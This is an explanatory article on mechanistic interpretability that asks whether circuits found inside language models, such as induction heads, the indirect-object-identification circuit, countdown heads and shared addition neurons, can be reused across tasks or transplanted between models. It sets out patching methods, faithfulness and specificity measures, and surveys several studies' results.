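# Can circuits found inside language models be reused to build new ones?

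## What is a circuit, and what would make it reusable?

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that carries out one recognisable piece of the network's computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs, have found circuits in image classifiers and language models. One circuit in language models continues a sequence of words that appeared earlier in the text. Another identifies which of two friends in a sentence receives a ring. Circuits form during training without anyone designing them, and researchers find them afterwards by experiment.

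Circuits that recur might serve as reusable parts. An engineer could extract them from trained models and combine them into a new model with little or no training. For that to work, a circuit has to do its job outside the model it came from. Most circuit research has instead aimed to explain the model that contains the circuit.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for what comes next.

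Between input and output, the model keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned representation of the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output to the vector.

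The components are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One pair of matrices (query and key) determines the weights, and a separate pair (value and output) determines what information the head copies. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons.

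For a model with two layers, the final vector at any position is a plain sum:

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Here e is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the summed outputs of the attention heads in each layer, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the MLP blocks. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early component writes stays there unless a later one cancels it. A head in layer 1 can therefore affect an MLP block in layer 40 directly. Elhage and colleagues describe the link between any two such components with "virtual weights", the output matrix of the earlier one multiplied by the input matrix of the later one. If the product is close to zero, what the earlier component writes has little direct effect on the later one.

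This design makes a model easier to take apart in one respect and harder in another. Each head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads can write to separate regions of the stream without interfering with one another. In a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, most heads did not interact substantively with other heads. But any component may come to depend on any earlier one, and the model contains no record of these dependencies.

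### A simple circuit: the induction head

Suppose the input is the token sequence A B C A B. A good guess at the next token is C, since C followed B last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the attention heads that complete such patterns "induction heads".

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two heads together form the circuit. At the position of C, the previous-token head attends one position back and adds a vector to the stream that marks the preceding token as B. Later, at the second B, the induction head attends to the position of C because the mark there matches B. It then copies C into the stream, which raises the logit of C.

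Elhage and colleagues worked this out in small models with attention heads but no MLP blocks. A single-layer model cannot implement this circuit, because the second head has to read what the first has written. The circuit also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, so the heads are matching and copying. Large models form many induction heads too, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the mechanism grows more complex in models with more layers and MLP blocks.

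Copying only the induction head into a new model would not be enough to reuse the circuit in this example, because the head would look for marks that nothing in the new model writes.

### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of a model's computation graph that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and an edge joins two components if the output of one can reach the input of the other. A behaviour is usually defined as a set of prompts on which the model does the same thing.

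The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Take the prompt A B C A, where the model should predict B, and the altered prompt A D C A, where it should predict D. Score the model by the logit of B minus the logit of D. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| First prompt, model unchanged | 4 |
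| Altered prompt, model unchanged | −4 |
| First prompt, induction head patched from the altered prompt | −2 |
| First prompt, some other head patched from the altered prompt | 3.8 |
| First prompt, induction head ablated | 1 |

The two unchanged runs differ by 8 points. Patching the induction head moves the score by 6 points, or 75% of that difference, while patching the other head moves it by 0.2 points, or 2.5%. The induction head is therefore a strong candidate for the circuit, and the other head is not.

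The last row shows ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. The score falls from 4 to 1, so the head was contributing 3 points in favour of B. Patching lowers the score further because it replaces that contribution with 3 points in favour of D, the wrong answer, whereas ablation only removes it.

To get from single components to a circuit, researchers repeat the experiment backwards through the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then for the heads that most affected those heads, and so on. This variant, path patching, tests particular routes between components. Running the model once for each connection, or edge, is slow, so later methods avoid this. Barez and colleagues explain that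 edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but misses some nonlinear effects. Other methods train a mask, a list of ones and zeros that says which units to keep. Masks tend to give sparser circuits, but the result can vary with the training settings.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A candidate circuit has to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. It is necessary if the model performs the behaviour worse when researchers ablate the circuit, and sufficient if the model still performs it when they ablate everything else. Researchers measure sufficiency with faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's output.

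In the example, the intact model scores 4. If it scores 0 with every component ablated and 3.6 with only the two-head circuit left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the circuit lowers the score to 1, the circuit accounts for 3 of the 4 points, so its necessity is 0.75. The two figures differ because other components can compensate when the circuit is ablated. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the general point that a high faithfulness score shows what a circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on it. Papers also define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often reserve "faithful" for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient, so readers have to check which definition a reported score uses.

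The set of edges sufficient for a behaviour can also be larger than a set necessary for it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the circuits behind animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, yet the circuits that sufficed for the behaviour were often large and spread out. For reuse, the larger set matters, because the behaviour could not be rebuilt from those 20 edges alone.

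Any large enough set of components will do something, so a circuit also needs to be compared with chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and all 75 outperformed every random set. Such results make it hard to dismiss circuits as an artefact of the search, but circuits can still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time. The unexplained part is a bigger problem when a circuit is reused to build something than when it is only used as an explanation.

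### Which unit to use

Most circuit studies use attention heads and MLP blocks as their nodes. These are convenient because each has its own weight matrices, which a researcher can ablate or copy. But they are coarse, since a single head may do several jobs and an MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Some studies also leave MLP blocks out of the search. Merullo and colleagues, for example, patched only the paths between attention heads and let the model recompute its MLP blocks as usual. That is reasonable for tracing how heads interact, but the resulting list of heads is not a complete list of the circuit's parts, because MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

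Single neurons are finer units, but many respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

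A third choice is the learned feature, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Circuits made of features are easier for a person to read, but some of these methods replace the model's MLP blocks with an approximation, so the circuit may capture only part of what the original does. Features are also hard to reuse because many different weights read and write the same direction, so there is no single matrix to extract. Attempts at reuse therefore tend to work with heads, blocks or masks over individual weights, and some use units as large as a whole block of layers.

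### From circuits to building blocks

The modern study of circuits began with image classifiers. Olah and colleagues examined one, InceptionV1, and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had found neurons that detect curves in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They also set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, based on their account of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the trained one. They did this to check their explanation, but the result was in effect a replacement for the trained circuit.

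The case for recurrence was weaker in language models. By 2023 researchers had described several circuits, each for its own narrow task, and critics asked what we would learn from a collection of them. Merullo and colleagues described the worst case, in which a model handles every task in its own way and having a circuit for each one leaves us no better off than having the whole model. But when they compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI, they found that the circuits shared about 78% of their most important heads. They concluded that it "may yet be possible" to explain large models through a fairly small number of "task-general algorithmic building blocks".

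Other researchers extend that hope from explaining networks to building them. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) describe a vision, shared by several earlier papers, of breaking a network into "Lego-like pieces" that each do one task. They argue that once the basic circuits are known, builders could join them to handle complex tasks without searching for a new circuit for every combination. Software engineers had separately arrived at a similar idea. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) splits trained image classifiers into modules and builds models for new problems from those modules without retraining.

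The obvious reason to reuse circuits is to build new models with less training. The usual way to reuse a network today is transfer learning, which trains an existing model further on a new task. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) points out that this still requires a round of training and gives no way to replace one piece of the model's logic.

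Swapping out a piece of a model would allow targeted repair. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) corrects individual facts in a language model by editing the circuits that handle them, but the method is limited by the work of finding a new circuit for each fact. The paper compares 200 such circuits in GPT-2 Large, pair by pair, and finds that they overlap substantially more than random sets of the same sizes. It suggests storing representative circuits as starting points for later edits. This would reuse information about where to edit, which is more modest than reusing the weights.

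Reuse would also make inspection easier. A safety team could examine a part once and rely on the findings wherever the part appeared, but only if the part behaved the same way in each place.

### Four tests for a reusable part

Programmers can reuse a function that sorts a list because it has a defined input (a list), a defined output (the same list in order) and no hidden dependence on the program around it. They can call it from any program without reading its code. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which is about reasoning skills rather than circuits, similarly describes a module as reusable wherever its local prerequisites are met.

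An induction head compares badly with the sorting function. It takes the whole residual stream as input and relies on information that another head wrote there in a particular direction. It writes its output back into the stream, where every later component can read it. Researchers have to discover all of this by experiment because nothing in the model documents it. A model would have circuit-level modularity if its circuits were specific, composable and portable through a stable interface. Four increasingly demanding tests show how close a model comes to this, and a model that passes one may fail the next.

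**Recurrence.** A circuit recurs if it turns up again on other examples of a task, on other tasks, or in other models. Researchers can start by counting shared components, but some overlap occurs by chance. Two random sets of 30 heads from a model with 300 share 3 on average. The count also depends on how many heads the researcher treats as important, and Merullo and colleagues, who kept the top 2%, acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. Since a head might do different jobs in two tasks, good evidence includes an intervention on the shared heads that has the same effect in both. When a circuit recurs in another model, the match is usually in the algorithm. Barez and colleagues call this weak universality and find it better supported than strong universality, the claim that the internal representations converge as well.

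A task's circuit has **specificity** if ablating it harms that task more than others. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right in both addition and translation. If ablating the addition circuit cuts addition to 20% and translation to 85%, the circuit is specific. If translation falls to 25% too, the ablation has disrupted something that both tasks need. Specificity is in tension with recurrence, because a component that many tasks share cannot be specific to any one of them. It could still be specific to an operation, such as copying an earlier token. Ablating it should then harm every task that needs copying and spare the rest, so a convincing experiment has to include both kinds of task.

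Circuits for separate operations are **composable** if they predictably perform a further operation when joined. For example, joining a circuit that finds the last word of a sentence to one that makes a word plural should give the plural of the last word. If each works 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the pair should succeed about 81% of the time. A result of 40% would mean that the circuits interfere. Wei and colleagues observe that earlier work on composition measured success by whether a merged circuit still performed the original tasks. This is easier to show, but it only shows that the circuits can share a model, not that they can work together on something new.

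A circuit is **portable** if it keeps its function when someone copies its weights from a donor model into a receiver. The receiver should lack the function beforehand and gain it without further training, since training might build the function from scratch. Copying weights from an unrelated head in the same way should not give the receiver the function.

Strong evidence on the first three tests would not settle this one. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Two models can therefore run the same algorithm in incompatible coordinates. For example, in a two-dimensional stream, the donor's previous-token head might write its output along (1, 0) while the receiver's induction head reads along (0, 1). The dot product of these directions is zero, so the transplanted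 head would contribute nothing, even though both circuits work perfectly in their original models.

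## Do language models use the same circuits for different tasks?

Researchers have looked for circuits, or parts of circuits, that one model uses for several tasks. They started with a narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 Small, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Take the prompt "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to". The next word should be "Matthew", and a model can find it by ruling out the name that appears twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small does this. They found 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Three steps do most of the work:

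1. At the second "Robert", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "Robert". Induction heads respond to the same repetition by attending to the word after the first "Robert". Both kinds of head write a record of the repetition into the residual stream at the second "Robert".
2. At the last word, "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "Robert" and read that record. They write a signal into the stream at "to" that marks "Robert" as a name to avoid.
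3. Mover heads, also at "to", copy whatever they attend to and raise its logit. They attend to names in general, but the signal from the inhibition heads changes their queries, the vectors that determine where they attend. They then attend less to "Robert" and more to "Matthew".

Wang and colleagues tested this account for faithfulness, completeness (whether the circuit leaves anything out) and minimality (whether it includes anything unnecessary). The results supported the account but pointed to gaps in it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the task at 79.7%.

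Steps 2 and 3 suppress some candidates and copy another, which would help with any task where the answer is one of several words already in the prompt.

### The same heads on a second task

Merullo and colleagues tested this idea on a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Each prompt starts with one solved example so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 Small did poorly on the task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. They reproduced the IOI circuit in that model and then traced the Colored Objects circuit in the same way.

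| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads find "Robert" | Largely the same heads find "pencil" |
| Guide the final choice | Inhibition heads signal "not Robert" | Content gatherer heads signal "pencil" |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Largely the same mover heads copy "blue" |
| Push down a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers the logit of "Robert" | The negative mover head is almost inactive |

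The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these appear in both, which gives the 78% overlap. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which only the IOI circuit uses, and the three content gatherer heads, which only the Colored Objects circuit uses. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads, so two random sets the size of these circuits would share about two heads.

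Merullo and colleagues also checked the role of the content gatherer heads by stopping them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The circuits for two other tasks overlapped much less with the IOI circuit. In one task, the model completed a year so that it came after a given year. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit also appeared in the IOI circuit, and 4 appeared in the Colored Objects circuit. In the other, the model named the capital of a country. That circuit had 16 components, and the only ones it shared with the IOI and Colored Objects circuits were four of its seven mover heads. This fits the idea that models reuse components for individual steps, since naming a capital also ends with copying something to the output, but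 the earlier step of recalling a fact is different. Overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared function, because unrelated tasks can share components too.

### Repairing one circuit with knowledge of the other

GPT-2 Medium always answered Colored Objects prompts with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so their signal did not help the mover heads distinguish the right colour from the wrong ones.

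Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, with their attention split equally between them. If the question was about the blue pencil, the heads attended to "black" and "yellow". Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

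This is stronger evidence than the overlap because it tested a specific prediction from IOI, that inhibition heads should steer mover heads away from colours as they do from names. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The inhibition and mover heads therefore interacted in the same way on two very different kinds of prompt.

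The change in the mover heads is more informative than the jump in accuracy, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the logit of anything it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to raise accuracy.

Merullo and colleagues suggest why the model does not make this repair itself. The content gatherer heads sit in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object matters may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use. If so, a working subcircuit can still be useless for a task whose inputs are not ready by the layer where it sits, and anyone placing a circuit in a new model would face the same constraint.

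The study is now mainly of historical importance. It gave the first detailed case of a larger circuit serving two tasks, but in a model that was already four years old. Its preliminary checks on bigger versions of GPT-2 also gave less clear results. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the important IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on both tasks, even though none ranked in the top ten for both. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so counting shared heads is a poor way to look for shared functions.

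### A countdown subcircuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

More recent work has found shared subcircuits in larger models. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model about 200 times the size of GPT-2 Medium. It describes three attention heads that track how much text remains before a target length.

Researchers first asked the model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to 10 words, the model almost always got the length exactly right. At 24 words, its median error was still below four words.

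The researchers used activation patching to find where the model keeps the target length. Suppose one prompt asks for 7 words and another for 12, and both answers begin "She saw the moon through her". The 7-word sentence should end with "telescope", while the 12-word sentence should continue with something else. The researchers stopped the 12-word answer after these six words and replaced part of its residual stream with the corresponding part from the 7-word prompt. If the logit of "telescope" rose, that part of the stream carried the target length.

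The model stores the sentence length mainly at the token "-word", directly after the number in the prompt. Patching this token from about layer 4 onwards made the model much more likely to end the sentence early. The effect almost disappeared after layer 18, which suggests that the model has copied the length to later positions by then.

The researchers then measured how much each head in layer 18 carried from "-word" to each position in the answer. Only three heads, L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30, carried a noticeable amount. L18H28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, L18H24 in the middle, and L18H30 at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and is largest just before the target length, in both short and long sentences. The evidence for these heads is weaker than the evidence for layer 18, because the researchers chose them by the size of their outputs and did not ablate them.

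**Inferred lengths.** Llama also counts down when the prompt never mentions a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of 20 characters, each between backticks, the model tends to predict that a third string will also end at about 20 characters. Dunefsky and colleagues suspected that the model stores each string's length at its closing backtick. They took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the first two closing backticks with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as when the whole prompt contained short strings.

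The model represents these inferred lengths in much the same way as explicit ones. A head attends to earlier positions whose key vectors match the query at the current position. The researchers collected the countdown heads' keys from sentence requests, random strings and DNA sequences, then matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another kind with the most similar key. The matched lengths fell close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97, as if each word were equivalent to a fixed number of characters. This is only a correlation, but it supports the view that the same heads read both kinds of length.

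The keys would also make the subcircuit hard to extract. In this model, every group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values, and all three countdown heads belong to the same group. Copying these three heads would mean copying key and value matrices that five other heads also use.

To find further uses without choosing tasks in advance, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes, which are vectors used to detect a pattern in a model's activations. They built each probe for a chosen distance from the end of a sentence, by taking the average attention output of layer 18 at that distance and subtracting the average at all other positions. They then searched 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and 5,000 chatbot conversations for places where the layer's output matched a probe.

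The probes responded strongly near the end of:

- tweets quoted in news articles
- DNA sequences that follow others of the same length
- cryptographic hashes, which have a fixed number of characters
- cells in plain-text tables
- haiku, coin-toss sequences and rounded numbers.

The tweets are an example of an inferred limit. Nothing in the article marks where a tweet begins or how long it can be, so the model has to recognise the tweet before it can count down to the limit.

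This search shows what kinds of text the heads respond to, but not how common each kind is. The researchers used another language model to summarise the strongest responses and then chose interesting cases by hand, so their list may leave out responses that have nothing to do with counting. They also did not ablate the heads on these texts to see whether the model's predictions got worse. The DNA sequences found in the search did inspire the experiments on repeated strings, which provide better evidence for that case.

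### Numbers, months and hours

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months share several important parts. Head 4.4 (head 4 in layer 4) detects neighbouring members of a sequence, and head 7.11 passes this information to the last position. Head 9.1 attends to the most recent member and promotes the next one. MLP 9, the MLP block in layer 9, appears to do most of the computation that finds the next member. Ablating any one of the three heads cut performance on every task by more than 25%, and ablating MLP 9 cut it by more than 90%.

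They then looked for similar heads in Llama-2-7B and ablated them on other mathematical prompts. The model failed on at least 96% of sequences that go up in twos, such as "2 4 6", and on at least 98% of two-digit additions. When they ablated random heads instead, it failed on 33% of the additions. Addition therefore depends on some of the same heads as counting up, but those heads may not perform the same step in both. They might be needed for handling numbers in general.

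*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a shared step. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, although earlier work had shown that language models arrange months in one. It uses the same addition step for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

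The researchers showed this by patching the intermediate sum from one task into another. They first trained a small subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream, to isolate the result of each task, and then patched only that part. When they patched the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. It gave one of the two expected numbers in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Both 14 and 2 correspond to February, so a circuit that worked only with months would not need to distinguish them.

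Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2% of that block. Ablating them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Ablating the rest of the block instead left accuracy at 86%. Nearly all the neurons that the researchers identified for tasks involving months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

The neurons represent a sum as a position on each of several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 2πn/T. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. It shares a position with the other even numbers on the circle with period 2, and with other numbers ending in 2 on the circle with period 10. Circles with longer periods separate 22 from 2 and 12. Each group of neurons writes to a circle with one period, and their outputs add up to a vector pointing at the sum. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal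 numbers but not 7 weekdays, 12 months or 24 hours.

This subcircuit is more like the sorting function from the previous section than the IOI heads are, because it produces an intermediate result with a clear meaning that several tasks can use. But all the swaps took place inside one model, whose other components had been trained alongside the 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues also did not trace how the model turns 14 into "February". That later step seems to cause many of the model's errors, because on months questions that the model got wrong, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the patching tests.

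### Changing the format of a task

A circuit that serves several tasks should keep working when the same task is written differently. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 13 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, sums written in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% on digits but 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

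For each format, the researchers took the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answer. They measured overlap with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The score between digits and English averaged 0.145, so about a quarter of the neurons in each set were also in the other. For Spanish and Italian, the share was about one in seven or eight. Random sets would share one neuron in a hundred. These figures are not comparable with the 78% for GPT-2 Medium, because that study counted whole attention heads.

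The overlap is small, but models with more overlap between digits and English were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The same held for Spanish (r = 0.58), while the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. Similarly, on individual questions written in words, a model that made little use of its digit neurons almost always got the answer wrong. When it used them heavily, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. The circuit for digits thus seems to be necessary for the other formats but not sufficient, perhaps because the model also has to turn words into numbers that the circuit can use. de Varda and colleagues caution that they know which neurons the formats share but not what those neurons compute.

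Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) changed the format more in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long strings of the letters B and C, varying how many of each appeared. They found eight heads that carried the effect of these counts on the model's preference between "yes" and "no". To see whether the heads also mattered for ordinary language, they gave the model 16 short reports, some supporting one state of affairs and some its opposite, and asked whether more reports supported the first state than the second.

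| Heads ablated in the language task | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight random heads from matching layers | 0.8 points |
| Eight heads chosen with letter strings | 8.2 points |
| Eight heads chosen with written reports | 15.2 points |

The heads chosen with letters clearly played some part in the language task, but heads chosen for that task played a larger one. The letter heads' contribution is also unclear. Both formats asked for "yes" or "no", so these heads might weigh evidence or merely help produce those words. In a separate scan, the researchers tested the same heads on 1,024 combinations of letter order and possible answers, and the heads passed a strict test of their effect in only about 6% of the combinations. A circuit found with one kind of prompt can therefore play a part in other tasks, but it may not work equally well across all prompts.

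### The same algorithm in different models

Whether circuits recur between models is a separate question from whether they recur between tasks. The countdown heads in Llama are one of the more striking examples of recurrence between models. Dunefsky and colleagues plotted the heads' keys and found that target lengths lie in order along a curve. The heads' queries, which represent the current position in the text, lie along a similar curve. For L18H24 and L18H30, a query and a key match best when the current position equals the target length. L18H28 is slightly offset, so it responds earlier.

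*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) had found the same arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on a different task, deciding where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and attention heads "twist" this curve to estimate the distance to the edge. Causal interventions confirmed this account of Claude, but the only evidence that the two models match is the similarity of the shapes, and two of the researchers worked on both papers. That similarity can also depend on how much of the curve one examines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a model's character counts and explained 69% of the variation between 20 and 150 characters, but only 18% between 20 and 300.

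The heads that continue sequences also have counterparts in other models. Lan and colleagues found that head 5.25 in Llama-2-7B detects sequence members much as head 4.4 does in GPT-2 Small. Head 20.17 in Llama-2-7B promotes the next member, like head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small. Head 20.17 promoted the correct next token in 33.3% of tests, compared with an average of 0.46% for all heads in Llama-2-7B.

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, try to measure such similarities. They report that circuits in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families are 52–82% alike, but their results do not support this range. The 82% comes from comparing two Llama models of different sizes, and the highest figure for two different families is 73%. The lowest is 38%, for a task that involves working out what a pronoun refers to.

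The method raises further doubts. Uddin and colleagues leave out attention heads, which the IOI and countdown circuits depend on. They instead match learned features in different models that tend to be active on the same inputs, then count the connections that the matched circuits share. They don't compare the results to random circuits, so we can't tell how much of the similarity would arise by chance. They also give no confidence intervals for the scores. The study is therefore weak evidence that circuits recur across families, and its percentages don't measure how much of a circuit could be reused.

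Even if two models used exactly the same algorithm, their weights would not be interchangeable. The models use different coordinates, and their residual streams may also differ in size. GPT-2 Small's has 768 dimensions and Llama-2-7B's has 4,096, so head 9.1 from GPT-2 Small cannot read from or write to Llama-2-7B's stream without a conversion between them.

Components with the same name may also behave differently. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium both have negative mover heads. The one in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logit of the wrong name, which improves the answer, while those in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the right name, which makes the answer slightly worse. Although the two models use the same broad algorithm, swapping these heads between them could reverse the heads' effect, even if the dimensions matched.

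## Are shared components specific to the tasks that share them?

Two tasks that use the same attention head may both need the step it performs, such as copying a name. But a model may also need some components for everything it does, such as those that turn tokens into a form that later layers can use. Circuits for even unrelated tasks would then overlap, and the overlap would not identify a part with a distinct function.

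Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this by comparing the circuits of six tasks, most of which have little in common:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- IOI, the task of picking the right name
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

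They studied five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and another 200 to measure accuracy.

### How to measure consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani estimated the effect of patching each unit with two attribution methods. Both methods compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, then multiply the change in a unit's output by how sensitive the answer is to that output. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the sensitivity over five steps between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) computes the sensitivity with a modified backward pass that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next.

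For each prompt, the researchers kept the 10% of units with the highest scores as its circuit. They did this once with components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). A task's circuit consisted of every unit that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

**Reuse** measures consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 units and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, the share for that prompt is 85%. Low reuse means the model relies on different units for different examples of the task.

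They compared the circuits of two tasks using the Jaccard index, as de Varda and colleagues did for number formats. Suppose a model has 200 units and each circuit has 20. If the circuits share 14 units, they contain 26 different units in total, so the index is 14/26, or 0.54. Two random sets of 20 would share about 2 units out of 38, for an index of about 0.05.

An overlap ten times higher than chance is not necessarily strong evidence of a shared function. If the model needs those 14 units to produce any sensible output, every task's circuit would include them, and any two circuits would overlap far more than random sets of units. Ablating either circuit would also do far more damage than ablating random units. A random baseline can therefore show that a circuit matters, but not that it matters to one task in particular. To test specificity, researchers have to compare the circuit with that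 of an unrelated task.

Li and Subramani test this with the **specificity gap**. They measure how far accuracy on a task falls when they ablate its own circuit, then subtract the average fall on the same task when they ablate each of the other five circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 5 points on average, the gap is 65 points. If ablating the other circuits lowers it by 65 points on average, the gap is only 5.

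### Whole components are consistent but not specific

The two kinds of unit gave opposite results. The table also shows necessity, which here means how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating a circuit than from ablating a random control set, as a share of its original accuracy.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
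| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

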